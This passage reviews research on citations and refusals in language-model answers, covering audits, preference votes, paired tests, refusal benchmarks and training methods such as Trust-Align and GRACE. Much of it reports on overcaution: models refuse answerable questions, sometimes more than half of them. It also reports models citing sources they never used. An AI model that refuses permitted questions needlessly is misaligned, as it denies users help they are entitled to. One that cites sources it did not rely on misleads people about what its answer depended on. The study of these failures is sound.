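The average citation recall of 51.5% in the 2023 audit is a poor guide to current products, because the products it tested are out of date. Liu and colleagues left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, because neither offered citations within its answers in March 2023. By 2025, AI answers were a regular part of Google Search. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries in seven countries, Google returned an AI answer for 42% of those in the United States, and for more than half of all health queries. Newer assistants could also reason about the pages they found and discard irrelevant ones before answering. However, Zhang and colleagues found in their clinical test that incomplete support remains a problem in 2026.

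For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on 13 models with web search between March and May 2025. Users asked whatever they liked, read two anonymous answers and chose the better one. They tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a model check whether each citation supported its claim. Supporting citations and irrelevant ones were almost equally associated with winning (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Users may have preferred these answers for other reasons, but there is little sign that they distinguished supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

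Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in a general chat setting, with the citations hidden. Of 544 votes, 143 favored the version with search, 156 favored the one without, and 245 were ties. On factual questions, users preferred the version with search. Overall, access to sources did not make users like the answers noticeably less, but the model was free to say things that were not in those sources.

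Researchers seem to be more demanding readers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between pairs of cited answers to scientific questions. Each standard deviation increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5 percentage point lower chance of being chosen, while a wider spread of sources went with a 1.8 point higher chance. In a second set of 169 choices, answers whose citations did not match their reference list did clearly worse.

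These are also only correlations, but the difference between the two groups matters because companies train models on votes like these. Training on general users' votes could teach a model to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

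## The same questions answered with and without citations

A paired test has one model answer the same questions from the same documents with and without an instruction to cite. Unlike human ratings of usefulness, the test can directly measure how much citing reduces correctness.

### Small models in 2026

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In its system, FullCite, the model is meant to follow every claim with a document number and a verbatim quotation. The lightest version only instructs the model to do this. A stricter version blocks any text that breaks the format or does not occur in the source. An intermediate version replaces inexact quotations with the closest passage in the cited document. Both of these versions refuse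 to answer if the output is still invalid after three retries.

The table gives some of the scores, each out of 100. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions, and ExpertQA has questions from 32 fields. The yes/no rows show F1, an accuracy measure, and the other rows show how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer.

| | No citations | Instruction only | Quotations repaired | Quotations enforced |
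|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, factual | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| BioASQ, factual | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BioASQ, yes/no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| ExpertQA, yes/no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| ExpertQA, summaries | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

Asking for citations raised the scores, in one case by 43 points, but this may not mean the answers were more correct. Random guessing would score nearly 50 on the yes/no questions, so a score of 38.6 without citations probably reflects how the models phrased their answers more than what they knew. Overlap in wording with the reference answer is also a poor measure here, because quoting a document may increase the overlap without making the answer more correct.

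Refusals explain nearly all of the difference in ASQA scores between the three citing versions. The models refused 0.2% of questions when they only had an instruction, 41.7% when the software repaired quotations, and 56.6% when it enforced them. The instruction-only version scored 26.7. If refusals score zero and the other answers stay equally good, that score should fall to about 15.5 with repair and 11.6 with enforcement. The actual scores were 15.3 and 12.5. Many of the refusals were probably needless, since the researchers had already removed questions whose documents lacked explicit evidence, although they suspect that some of the remaining documents were still hard to quote.

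Refusals can't explain the drop in score on BioASQ's yes/no questions, because the models refused at most 5% of BioASQ questions. When only instructed to cite, they cited something in 36% of their yes/no answers. Enforcement raised that to about 90% and lowered the score by 12 to 18 points. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the higher score without enforcement because most of those answers had no citation. That is reasonable if the aim is grounded answers, but the lower score is still a drawback of enforcement.

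The size of the passages a model may cite seems to affect correctness much less than citation quality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, gave four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, complete documents divided into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences. Moving from single sentences to the chunk size that gave each model its best citations improved citation quality by 18–59%, while answer correctness changed by −2.3% to +4.4%. All the answers had citations, so the experiment cannot show how they compare with answers without citations.

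Studies that compare newer commercial models with each other disagree. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), the OpenAI models cited the most and had 39–59% of their facts confirmed, while Claude Opus 4.5, which cited less, had 77% confirmed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant relationship between how often six chatbots cited sources and how accurate they were. Neither study tested a model on the same questions with and without citations, so it remains uncertain how much coverage and helpfulness the strongest current models lose when they have to cite sources.

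### LongCite and the correctness ratio

The clearest paired test is an older one, from *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). It used 1,000 questions and summarizing tasks in English and Chinese, each with a long document or set of documents. In one condition, the model received the text and the question and answered. In the other, the text's sentences were numbered, and the model also received one worked example and had to cite sentence numbers as it wrote. The researchers then removed the citations and had GPT-4o grade both answers against a reference answer.

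Their correctness ratio is

CR = C / C_LQA × 100%,

where C is the correctness score with citations and C_LQA is the score for ordinary long-document question answering. A ratio below 100% means that citing made the answers worse. The overall ratio is the average of the ratios for five groups of tasks, so it can differ slightly from the ratio of the average scores.

| | Without citations | With citations | Correctness ratio |
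|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 69.4 | 88% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78.3 | 77.6 | 99% |
| GLM-4 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 95% |
| Mistral Large | 76.4 | 73.6 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5 | 62.0 | 95% |
| GLM-4-9B | 70.8 | 62.3 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 52.1 | 86% |
| LongCite-9B (after training) | 65.6 | 70.4 | 109% |
| LongCite-8B (after training) | 67.6 | 71.7 | 107% |

All seven untrained models fell below 100%. The two smallest lost a lot, but so did GPT-4o, so general ability did not prevent the loss. The loss also depended on the type of task. On HotpotQA, where a question requires combining a few facts, the seven ratios average 99%, and Claude 3 Sonnet improved. On summaries of government reports, the ratios average 87%, and GPT-4o's score fell from 61.3 to 46.0.

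Training models on answers with citations reversed the loss. Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4 write questions and answers about tens of thousands of documents, then add citations to the finished answers. They trained two small models on the resulting 44,600 examples. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same questions and answers with the citations removed. The "without citations" scores in the last two rows of the table come from these copies.

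The researchers compared some of the answers by hand and concluded that citing had helped the trained models find evidence and use the whole document. Their non-citing twins tended to rely on the beginning. This fits the scores, since the largest gains were on government reports, with ratios of 116% and 128%, compared with 101% to 110% on the other tasks.

The 109% for LongCite-9B probably overstates its gain, because its twin was a weak baseline. GLM-4-9B's official chat version scored 70.8 without citations, about the same as LongCite-9B's 70.4 with them. So for this model, training removed the loss from citing but did not produce better answers than the official version already gave. The evidence of improvement is stronger for LongCite-8B, which beat the official Llama-3.1-8B by more than 11 points.

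### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can also avoid the loss by writing the answer first and adding citations later. With GLM-4, Zhang and colleagues' own version of this method left the answer unchanged, so its correctness ratio was 100% by design. Its citation quality (the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision) was 65.8, almost the same as the 65.4 for citing while writing, which had a correctness ratio of 95%. Work on mathematics similarly uses a second model to translate a finished solution into a checkable form.

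The method that produced the best citations also produced the least correct answers. When GLM-4 received only the sentences retrieved by a search and cited them as it wrote, its citation quality rose to 79.1, but its correctness ratio fell to 79% overall and 44% on government reports.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B for nearly all the methods. The datasets were ALCE, the benchmark from Gao and colleagues; LongBench-Cite, from the LongCite paper; REASONS, which contains sentences from scientific papers that need a citation; and FEVER, which contains claims to verify.

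In the paper, coverage means the share of the reference citations that appear in a response, not the share of questions that receive an answer. The table below labels it "references found". Citation correctness is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measured against the reference citations. Each cell gives the result for citing while writing, then for citing afterwards.

| | References found | Citation correctness | Seconds per item |
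|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, simple retrieval | 34% / 62% | 32% / 34% | 6.5 / 9.1 |
| ALCE, advanced method | 37% / 75% | 21% / 42% | 17.2 / 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite, simple retrieval | 58% / 78% | 17% / 9% | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| LongBench-Cite, advanced method | 65% / 78% | 12% / 12% | 17.5 / 9.7 |
| REASONS, simple retrieval | 80% / 81% | 28% / 27% | 4.1 / 10.1 |
| REASONS, advanced method | 97% / 99% | 27% / 26% | 9.6 / 6.6 |
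| FEVER, simple retrieval | 70% / 75% | 77% / 67% | 3.0 / 2.8 |
| FEVER, advanced method | 27% / 74% | 94% / 77% | 3.4 / 2.4 |

The advanced method for citing while writing has the model reason step by step about the evidence. The advanced method for citing after writing repeatedly retrieves evidence for a finished draft and checks it. The researchers also tested models trained for citation on some of the datasets, and versions without retrieval.

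Adding citations afterwards found more of the reference citations in every row, though the difference on REASONS was negligible. Neither approach was consistently better on citation correctness. The advanced version of citing afterwards was faster than its counterpart on all four datasets, but the simple retrieval version took more than twice as long as its counterpart on REASONS.

Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. The paper defines citation recall and coverage almost identically, yet on ALCE the advanced method for citing afterwards has a recall of 32% and a coverage of 75%. On the same dataset, citing afterwards scored 88% for citation correctness without retrieval and 34% with it, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that retrieval helps most.

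The study also doesn't show which approach gives truer answers. Human judges rated 78% of responses correct when the citations came after writing and 69% when they came during it, but a response counted as correct if the cited sources supported all its claims. And on FEVER and REASONS, the claim or sentence already existed, so the model only had to add a citation to it or restate it with one.

### Drafting, verifying and rewriting

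More elaborate systems check the draft and rewrite it. In Qian, Fan and colleagues' *VeriCite* (2025), a model drafts an answer with citations from five retrieved passages. A small verifier checks whether the cited passages support each statement, and the system discards the statements that fail. Next, the model judges each passage separately and, if it is useful, answers the question from that passage alone. The verifier checks these statements too. Finally, the model combines everything that passed into one answer, under instructions not to change the content. This can take 12 calls to the model, compared with one for an ordinary cited answer.

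Qian and colleagues tested this on 2,948 questions from four datasets. The table compares VeriCite's average results across the datasets with those of a plain instruction to cite.

| | Answer correctness, plain | Answer correctness, VeriCite | Citation quality, plain | Citation quality, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 44.4 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.2 | 23.8 | 50.0 | 57.2 |
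| GLM-4-9B | 27.8 | 28.2 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 27.7 | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.6 | 30.6 | 47.2 | 57.6 |

Citation quality rose by 6 to 12 points, while average correctness hardly changed. All five models did better with VeriCite on ASQA's factual questions but worse on ELI5's requests for explanations, where correctness fell by 12–17% of its original value. LongCite's untrained models also lost more on long summaries than on HotpotQA's factual questions, so tests that use only factual questions may underestimate the loss.

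The researchers reran Llama3-8B on ASQA without the verifier. Answer correctness barely changed, from 41.63 to 41.59, but citation quality fell from 77.7 to 68.9. The verifier therefore removed many poorly supported statements without losing the expected facts, perhaps because other statements contained the same facts. Removing the passage-by-passage step lowered correctness more, to 38.57. The researchers did not repeat these tests on ELI5, where the losses occurred.

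VeriCite filters its statements with the same kind of automatic checker that Gao and colleagues' method then uses to score its citations, which could inflate the improvement. A small check suggests the effect is modest. On 200 questions, citation quality was 80.1 with the usual verifier and 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and unrelated model. It was 73.0 when Llama3-8B verified its own statements.

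### Why citing might make answers worse

When a model answers and cites in one pass, finding a source for every sentence may take effort away from the answer. Inserting citation markers and quotations may also disrupt the writing. Or the citation requirement may make the model less likely to use information that isn't in the documents.

Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain much of the drop in LongCite, because the questions were about the supplied text and the model had all of it both with and without citations. Lost knowledge matters more when retrieval is incomplete, as in the Minecraft test, where models declined far more questions when Thakur and colleagues told them to use only the retrieved passage.

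Requiring a set format can reduce accuracy even when no citations are involved. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to solve problems in free text or in a set format such as JSON, which software uses to exchange data. Instructions to use a format lowered the average accuracy of each of the six open models by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, had no average loss. The open models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and then reformatted the answer.

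Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger loss for Haiku 4.5. On hard mathematics problems it got 88.7% right in free text and 52.5% in JSON. Asking for the same detailed steps in ordinary prose gave 80.7%, so the longer instructions explain only a small part of the fall. Much of the rest came from answers that ran out of space. That and Fan's more complicated format may be why Lee and colleagues saw no such loss. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all three conditions. But Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, so even strong models may lose accuracy on harder problems.

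In Fan's tests, too, answering first recovered most of the loss, including about 80% of it for Haiku. But this doesn't show whether the format or the divided effort caused the loss, because answering first removes both. A better test would have a model write the same citation markers in the same places without having to choose the sources. If the answers still got worse, the format would be the cause.

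The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues that made citing well easier or harder while keeping the citation format much the same. Correctness barely changed, so choosing sources may not take much away from the answer. The training results in LongCite also suggest that an unfamiliar format contributed to the original loss, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain it. However, training could also have made sources easier to find, so these results don't rule out divided effort between answering and citing.

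### Sources that did not produce the answer

Adding citations after the answer is written keeps the search for sources from changing it. But, as with GopherCite's quotations, the answer may not be based on the cited source. Suppose a model answers from memory that the town pool is open from ten to four on Easter Monday. A later search finds an old notice with the same hours, and the system cites it. The notice supports the sentence, but the model never consulted it, and the search may have missed a newer notice with different hours.

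Citing while writing doesn't reliably stop a model from answering from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six small open models that answered and cited in one pass. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, changed it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the new value had used the passages, and one that repeated the old value had relied on memory.

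Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. The rate depends on how implausible the change is. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the date moved by 2–5 years and 17.6% when it moved by 120–200 years. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) may explain this. Abbas and colleagues summarize it as finding that one 8-billion-parameter model chooses its citations in parallel with its answer, using shallow cues.

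Automatic checks of whether passages supported claims were no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory. Part of this failure was due to the checker, because the cited passages in Abbas and colleagues' experiment contained a different value from the claim and the checker still missed the mismatch. Abbas and colleagues argue that the failure is unavoidable, since a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it. Their argument is convincing for ordinary documents, where memory and source often agree.

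A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true can benefit from a good source even if the model did not use it. Whether the model used the source matters more when someone needs to know what the answer depended on. For example, if a source turns out to be wrong, correcting it in the document collection may not change an answer that the model gave from memory.

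## Refusing when the documents fall short: model size and training

Many of the refusals in the FullCite test were probably needless. There is little evidence that larger models refuse needlessly less often, even though they generally read documents better. Training has a bigger effect. It can teach a model to stop answering without support, but the model often starts refusing questions that its documents answer.

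### Evidence that gets worse by degrees

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on deliberately flawed questions and passages. They began with 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly from a single passage. Language models then rewrote the question or the passage to add a flaw, using one of 176 recipes. The flaws were ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts cannot settle.

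Each kind of flaw came in low, medium and high strengths. A low-strength flaw leaves the question answerable, while a medium or high one calls for a refusal. Suppose a swimming pool's price list gives the adult price as £6 in one line and £7 in another. The assistant should answer £6 if the £7 line is marked as last year's price, but refuse to choose if nothing shows which price is current.

Four models checked every rewritten example, and the researchers kept only the 1,600 that all four approved. A human expert reviewed a sample of 180 and accepted 93.1%. In a second set of 1,506 examples, each question came with ten passages, some of them irrelevant.

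The table shows the two kinds of error on the single-passage set.

| | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32–42% | about 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

Models that refused fewer answerable questions tended to answer more unanswerable ones, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates. GPT-4o refused 45 more of every 100 answerable questions than o4-mini did, and 17 more of every 100 unanswerable ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the extra refusals are worthwhile only when k, the harm of a wrong answer relative to that of a needless refusal, exceeds about 2.6. If unanswerable questions are three times as common, the break-even value of k falls to about 0.9.

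With ten passages, GPT-4o refused even more. It answered only 49 of roughly 450 answerable questions (total estimated from the published rates). Amazon's Nova Premier answered 357 of them, but also answered 53.7% of the unanswerable ones.

The prompt probably raised all the refusal rates. It allowed an answer only if the passages alone gave a complete one, and it listed seven refusal codes with instructions for choosing among them. An ordinary assistant would not be given a prompt like this. Since every model had the same prompt, the comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves.

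### Bigger models and longer reasoning

Muhamed and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within three older open families. They report answer accuracy (the share of answerable questions a model answered correctly) and refusal accuracy (the share of unanswerable questions it refused for the right reason).

The model families showed no common pattern as size increased. In Qwen 1.5, answer accuracy rose from 13.0% to 56.1% between 4 and 7 billion parameters, but refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had three times the refusal accuracy of the 8-billion version but slightly lower answer accuracy. OLMo 2's refusal accuracy rose from 5.1% to 19.3% as the model grew from 1 to 32 billion parameters, while its answer accuracy peaked at 7 billion.

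These figures show that the larger model was not always better at answering the questions it should have answered. In Llama's case, the increase in size may only have made the model more cautious. However, the figures don't isolate needless refusals, because wrong answers also lower answer accuracy.

Longer reasoning hardly helped Claude 4 Sonnet either. Muhamed and colleagues let it reason for up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) before responding, but its refusal accuracy never improved by as much as one percentage point, and its answer accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.1%. In the Minecraft test, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined far fewer answerable questions with its reasoning mode on. The effect of reasoning therefore seems to depend on the model or the task.

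Some newer models refuse harder questions more often. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports this for the GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions asked without documents. Gemini refused questions about lotteries most often, then basketball, then markets, which closely matched how badly it did on each. But predicting which questions it will probably get wrong from memory is a different skill from judging whether a document contains enough information to answer one.

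Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, tested ten recent models with a search tool on 889 questions that need several steps and have no proper answer. One such question might be "Which river runs through the birthplace of the first person to walk on Mars?" The model could search up to eight times, and the prompt did not suggest refusing. A response counted as correct if the model declined, asked for clarification or challenged the question for the right reason.

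The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, managed this on 42.9% of questions, and GPT-5.4 on 25.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 17.0%, about the same as the 16.2% of Qwen3.6-27B, which is roughly sixty times smaller. Searching made nine of the ten models worse, including Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 34.4% without the search tool. A model that has already found several of the facts it needs may be more likely to complete an answer than to refuse, although Xie and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

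That benchmark shows that size alone is not enough for a model to recognize an unanswerable question. But all its questions are unanswerable, so it cannot show whether models that correctly refuse more often also refuse more answerable questions.

Long prompts can also cause unhelpful refusals in recent models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a test with questions based on a false premise, where the most helpful response is to correct the premise. Claude Haiku refused 0% of these questions when the prompt was about 2,000 tokens long, 70.4% at 64,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 78.8% at 512,000 tokens, while Gemini Flash never exceeded 35%. The models hardly ever accepted the false premise at any length, so the extra refusals didn't protect users from that error. Supplying more documents as evidence could therefore reduce coverage somewhat by making the prompt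 longer.

### How Trust-Align builds its training data

GopherCite's developers could change how often it declined by moving a threshold. Song and colleagues instead used their pairs of preferred and faulty responses to train the model itself to decide when to decline, a method they call Trust-Align.

The researchers selected about 10,000 questions from the training sets of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, favoring those that are hard to answer without documents. For each question they retrieved 100 documents and picked five that together contained as many of the expected claims as all 100. They mixed relevant and irrelevant documents in different combinations to make about 70,000 pairs of a question and a document set. For the unanswerable pairs, they chose documents that resembled the useful ones but did not support the answer.

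GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses by combining the expected claims and their citations into an answer. For unanswerable questions, the preferred response was a standard refusal. To get realistic faulty responses, the researchers trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on the original datasets and collected its mistakes; 40,985 of its responses contained at least one of five types of error.

| Error | Responses with this error | Weight |
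|---|---|---|
| Answering when the documents are insufficient | 13,067 | 0.50 |
| Refusing when they are sufficient | 8,786 | 0.50 |
| Leaving out or misstating expected claims | 14,783 | 0.40 |
| Citing redundant documents | 12,656 | 0.34 |
| Citing documents that do not support the statement | 9,592 | 0.26 |

The researchers multiplied the severity of each error by its weight, added up the results, and kept the worse half of the responses, about 19,000. Finally, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the faulty one.

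### A score with three parts

Song and colleagues evaluate the trained models with

Trust-Score = (F1_GR + F1_AC + F1_GC) / 3.

The first part, F1_GR, measures whether the model answers the answerable questions and refuses the rest. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for refusing and one for answering. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. On ASQA, where 610 of 948 questions are answerable, a model that answers everything gets 78.3 for answering and 0 for refusing, so its F1_GR is 39.15.

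The second part, F1_AC, measures correctness. For each question, the researchers calculate the share of the expected claims in the documents that appears in the response. They average this share over the questions the model answered, then over all answerable questions, and combine the two averages. A needless refusal adds nothing to the second average, so it lowers the score. The third part, F1_GC, combines citation recall and citation precision.

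### Results on three datasets

The next table compares two versions of Llama-3.2-3B. One was trained with FRONT, an earlier method for teaching models to cite, and the other with Trust-Align. The first two rows of results are calculated from the published answer rates and refusal scores. Each cell gives FRONT's figure, then Trust-Align's.

| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions refused | 1% / 11% | 1% / 15% | 3% / 63% |
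| Unanswerable questions answered | 89% / 58% | 90% / 33% | 84% / 12% |
| Correctness (F1_AC) | 63.2 / 59.8 | 13.0 / 29.1 | 20.0 / 18.3 |
| Citation quality (F1_GC) | 57.5 / 84.2 | 19.2 / 45.7 | 42.0 / 55.9 |
| Trust-Score | 56.7 / 70.1 | 21.7 / 48.5 | 31.4 / 45.7 |

Trust-Align raised the combined score on all three datasets. Across nine models, it beat the competing methods in 26 of 27 comparisons. Correctness improved less consistently, rising for all nine models on QAMPARI, five on ELI5 and two on ASQA.

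On ASQA, the share of answerable questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered fell from 98.7% to 89.0%, a fairly small loss for a large improvement in citations. The loss on ELI5 was much bigger, though the combined score rose there too. Some of the ELI5 refusals may be more reasonable than they look, because a question counted as answerable even if only one claim out of three was supported, and a user might learn little from an answer with only that claim.

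Even so, the trade was better on ELI5 than on ASQA, because most ELI5 questions were unanswerable. If every answer to an answerable question is right and every answer to an unanswerable one is wrong, Trust-Align gave up 125 right answers and avoided 569 wrong ones on ELI5, and gave up 59 and avoided 106 on ASQA. The trade is worthwhile if k exceeds 0.22 on ELI5 and 0.56 on ASQA.

Models with similar combined scores can differ greatly in coverage. On ExpertQA, a dataset not used for training, Llama-3-8B with Trust-Align scored 54.9 and GPT-4, with prompting alone, scored 54.7. By the published figures, the Llama model refused about 62% of the answerable questions, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. The Llama model answered about 7% of the unanswerable ones, compared with about 64% for GPT-4. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

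### No steady improvement with size

The same calculation gives needless refusals for Trust-Align models of several sizes. This table uses ASQA.

| | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32% | 35% |

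Needless refusals did not fall steadily as the models grew. In most cases, models that refused fewer answerable questions answered more unanswerable ones, as in RefusalBench. The larger Qwen models show some sign of better judgment, since their two error rates add up to less than those of the smaller ones, but all of these models are small by current standards.

Whether training raised or lowered coverage depended a lot on how the model behaved beforehand. With only instructions and two examples, Llama-3-8B answered 1.5% of the ASQA questions, and training with Trust-Align raised this to 56.4%. Qwen2.5-7B answered too many questions when prompted. Training lowered its share from 92.1% to 59.5%, and its needless refusals rose from 3% to 28%.

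The training method also matters, but its effect varies by model. In RefusalBench, OLMo 2 models trained with DPO had better refusal accuracy at every size than those trained only to imitate good responses, and better answer accuracy at every size except 7 billion parameters. In Song and colleagues' ASQA results, DPO cut Llama-3.2-3B's needless refusals from 21% to 11% compared with imitation, but raised Llama-3-8B's from 20% to 32%.

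### Do answers from memory inflate the baseline?

Song and colleagues argue that the usual measure of correctness favors models that ignore the evidence requirement. If a question has four expected claims and the documents support two, a model that stays within the documents can supply at most half of the expected claims, while one that also uses its memory can supply all four. In general, the share of expected claims that a grounded model can supply is at most |A_G ∩ A_D| / |A_G|, where A_G is the set of expected claims and A_D is the set of claims that the documents support.

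Their correctness score reduces this advantage by ignoring expected claims that are missing from the documents. Some of the advantage remains, because a model may remember a claim that the documents also contain. The researchers found that models that answered more questions also gave more correct answers when the documents supported none of the expected claims. Those answers must have come from memory. GPT-4 answered from memory more than the models trained with Trust-Align.

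The argument is a sound criticism of the older measure, but it doesn't explain the loss on ASQA. The trained model refused 59 more questions there than the baseline did, even though the documents for those questions contained support. Song and colleagues themselves attribute the lower correctness score to these refusals. The baseline may have answered some of those questions from memory, but a model that judged the evidence perfectly would have answered them too.

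A fairer baseline is the same model trained with the same method but without unanswerable questions. Trained this way, Llama-3-8B answered every question and scored 56.5 for correctness on ASQA, compared with 53.9 when unanswerable questions were included. For Llama-2-7B, including them raised the score slightly, from 51.8 to 52.5. Including them raised citation quality by about 7 points in both models. By this comparison, learning to refuse lowered correctness by at most a few points, though the score counts only claims that the documents support.

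### Rewarding both answers and refusals

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tried to prevent either kind of error from dominating. They used several search methods to find passages for each training question. In half of the examples, they made sure the supporting passage was included, and in the other half they replaced it with a distracting one. The passages in both halves looked relevant, and the even split meant the model could not succeed by always answering or always refusing.

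Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and learns to favor those with higher rewards. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. One in the right format earns 0.5, plus 1 if the model correctly judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If it correctly judges the evidence sufficient, it can earn more by quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer. A correct refusal earns 1.5, so a good answer always earns more than a refusal when both are possible.

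A model trained this way may still offer a guess from memory after warning that the evidence is insufficient. Users who want only grounded answers can ignore the guess, and others still get some help that a plain refusal would not give.

The table gives results for the HotpotQA dataset and for QASPER, a dataset of questions about scientific papers. For answerable questions, it shows the share of responses that a grading model marked correct, and for unanswerable ones, the share that signaled insufficient evidence.

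| | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-chat, prompted | 69.3% | 72.1% | 68.9% | 76.0% |
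| Trust-Align, 8B | 9.7% | 97.6% | 22.6% | 88.7% |

On QASPER, GRACE taught both small models to recognize far more of the unanswerable questions. Qwen3-4B lost 4.6 percentage points on the answerable ones, while Llama-3.1-8B lost almost nothing. On HotpotQA, Qwen improved on both kinds of question, but Llama mostly switched from refusing too much to answering too much. So the method can improve a model's judgment, but it doesn't always. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the HotpotQA test had just 204 unanswerable questions.

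The much larger DeepSeek model, without special training, did worse than the trained Qwen3-4B on both kinds of QASPER question. This again suggests that training matters more than size.

The Trust-Align model refused so often on QASPER that it was nearly useless there. The comparison may be unfair, because Song and colleagues trained it to write longer cited answers to different kinds of questions. However, it also had high rates of needless refusal on ELI5 and ExpertQA, which suggests that it does refuse too often.

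### Finding the point where evidence becomes sufficient

A more precise test gives the model the same question with steadily improving evidence. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) made four versions of the evidence for each of 2,400 training questions. For a question such as "In which country was the director of this film born?", the first version has only loosely related text, the second names the director but not the birthplace, the third adds the birthplace, and the fourth adds further support or harmless extra text. The model should refuse to answer from the first two versions and answer from the last two.

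Their method trains the model on the right output for each version and also on the change between them. It compares the probability of the answer with that of a refusal through the score

s = log p(answer) − log p(refusal).

Training pushes s below zero for the second version and above zero for the third. It also penalizes a sharp drop in s when the extra text is added in the fourth.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with this method and with three alternatives. In the first alternative, the model was trained only on examples with sufficient evidence. In the second, it learned to say whether it was sure before answering. In the third, it learned a special rejection token that also influenced how it wrote.

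| | Refused insufficient evidence | Answered when evidence first became sufficient | Switched at exactly the right point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary training | 93.4% | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| Rejection token | 92.5% | 93.0% | 78.1% |
| Sure or unsure | often | 57.0% | not the best |
| Sufficient evidence only | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model with boundary training switched from refusing to answering at the right point most often, but the rejection token looks better for avoiding needless refusals. When the evidence first became sufficient, the model with boundary training still favored refusing in 16.7% of cases, compared with 7.0% for the rejection token. When the evidence was insufficient, its refusal rate was less than one percentage point higher. On separate unanswerable questions, it gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the rejection token.

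Redundant text was a particular problem. When the fourth version added it, the model kept a stable preference for the answer after boundary training in only 71.9% of cases, compared with 90.4% for the rejection token. The evidence was still sufficient, so any refusals the added text caused were unnecessary.

### Why refusing is easier to learn

During training, a model can learn that refusing earns a reward long before it learns to answer. This is because refusing takes only one step, while a correct answer may require several good searches and then sound reasoning.

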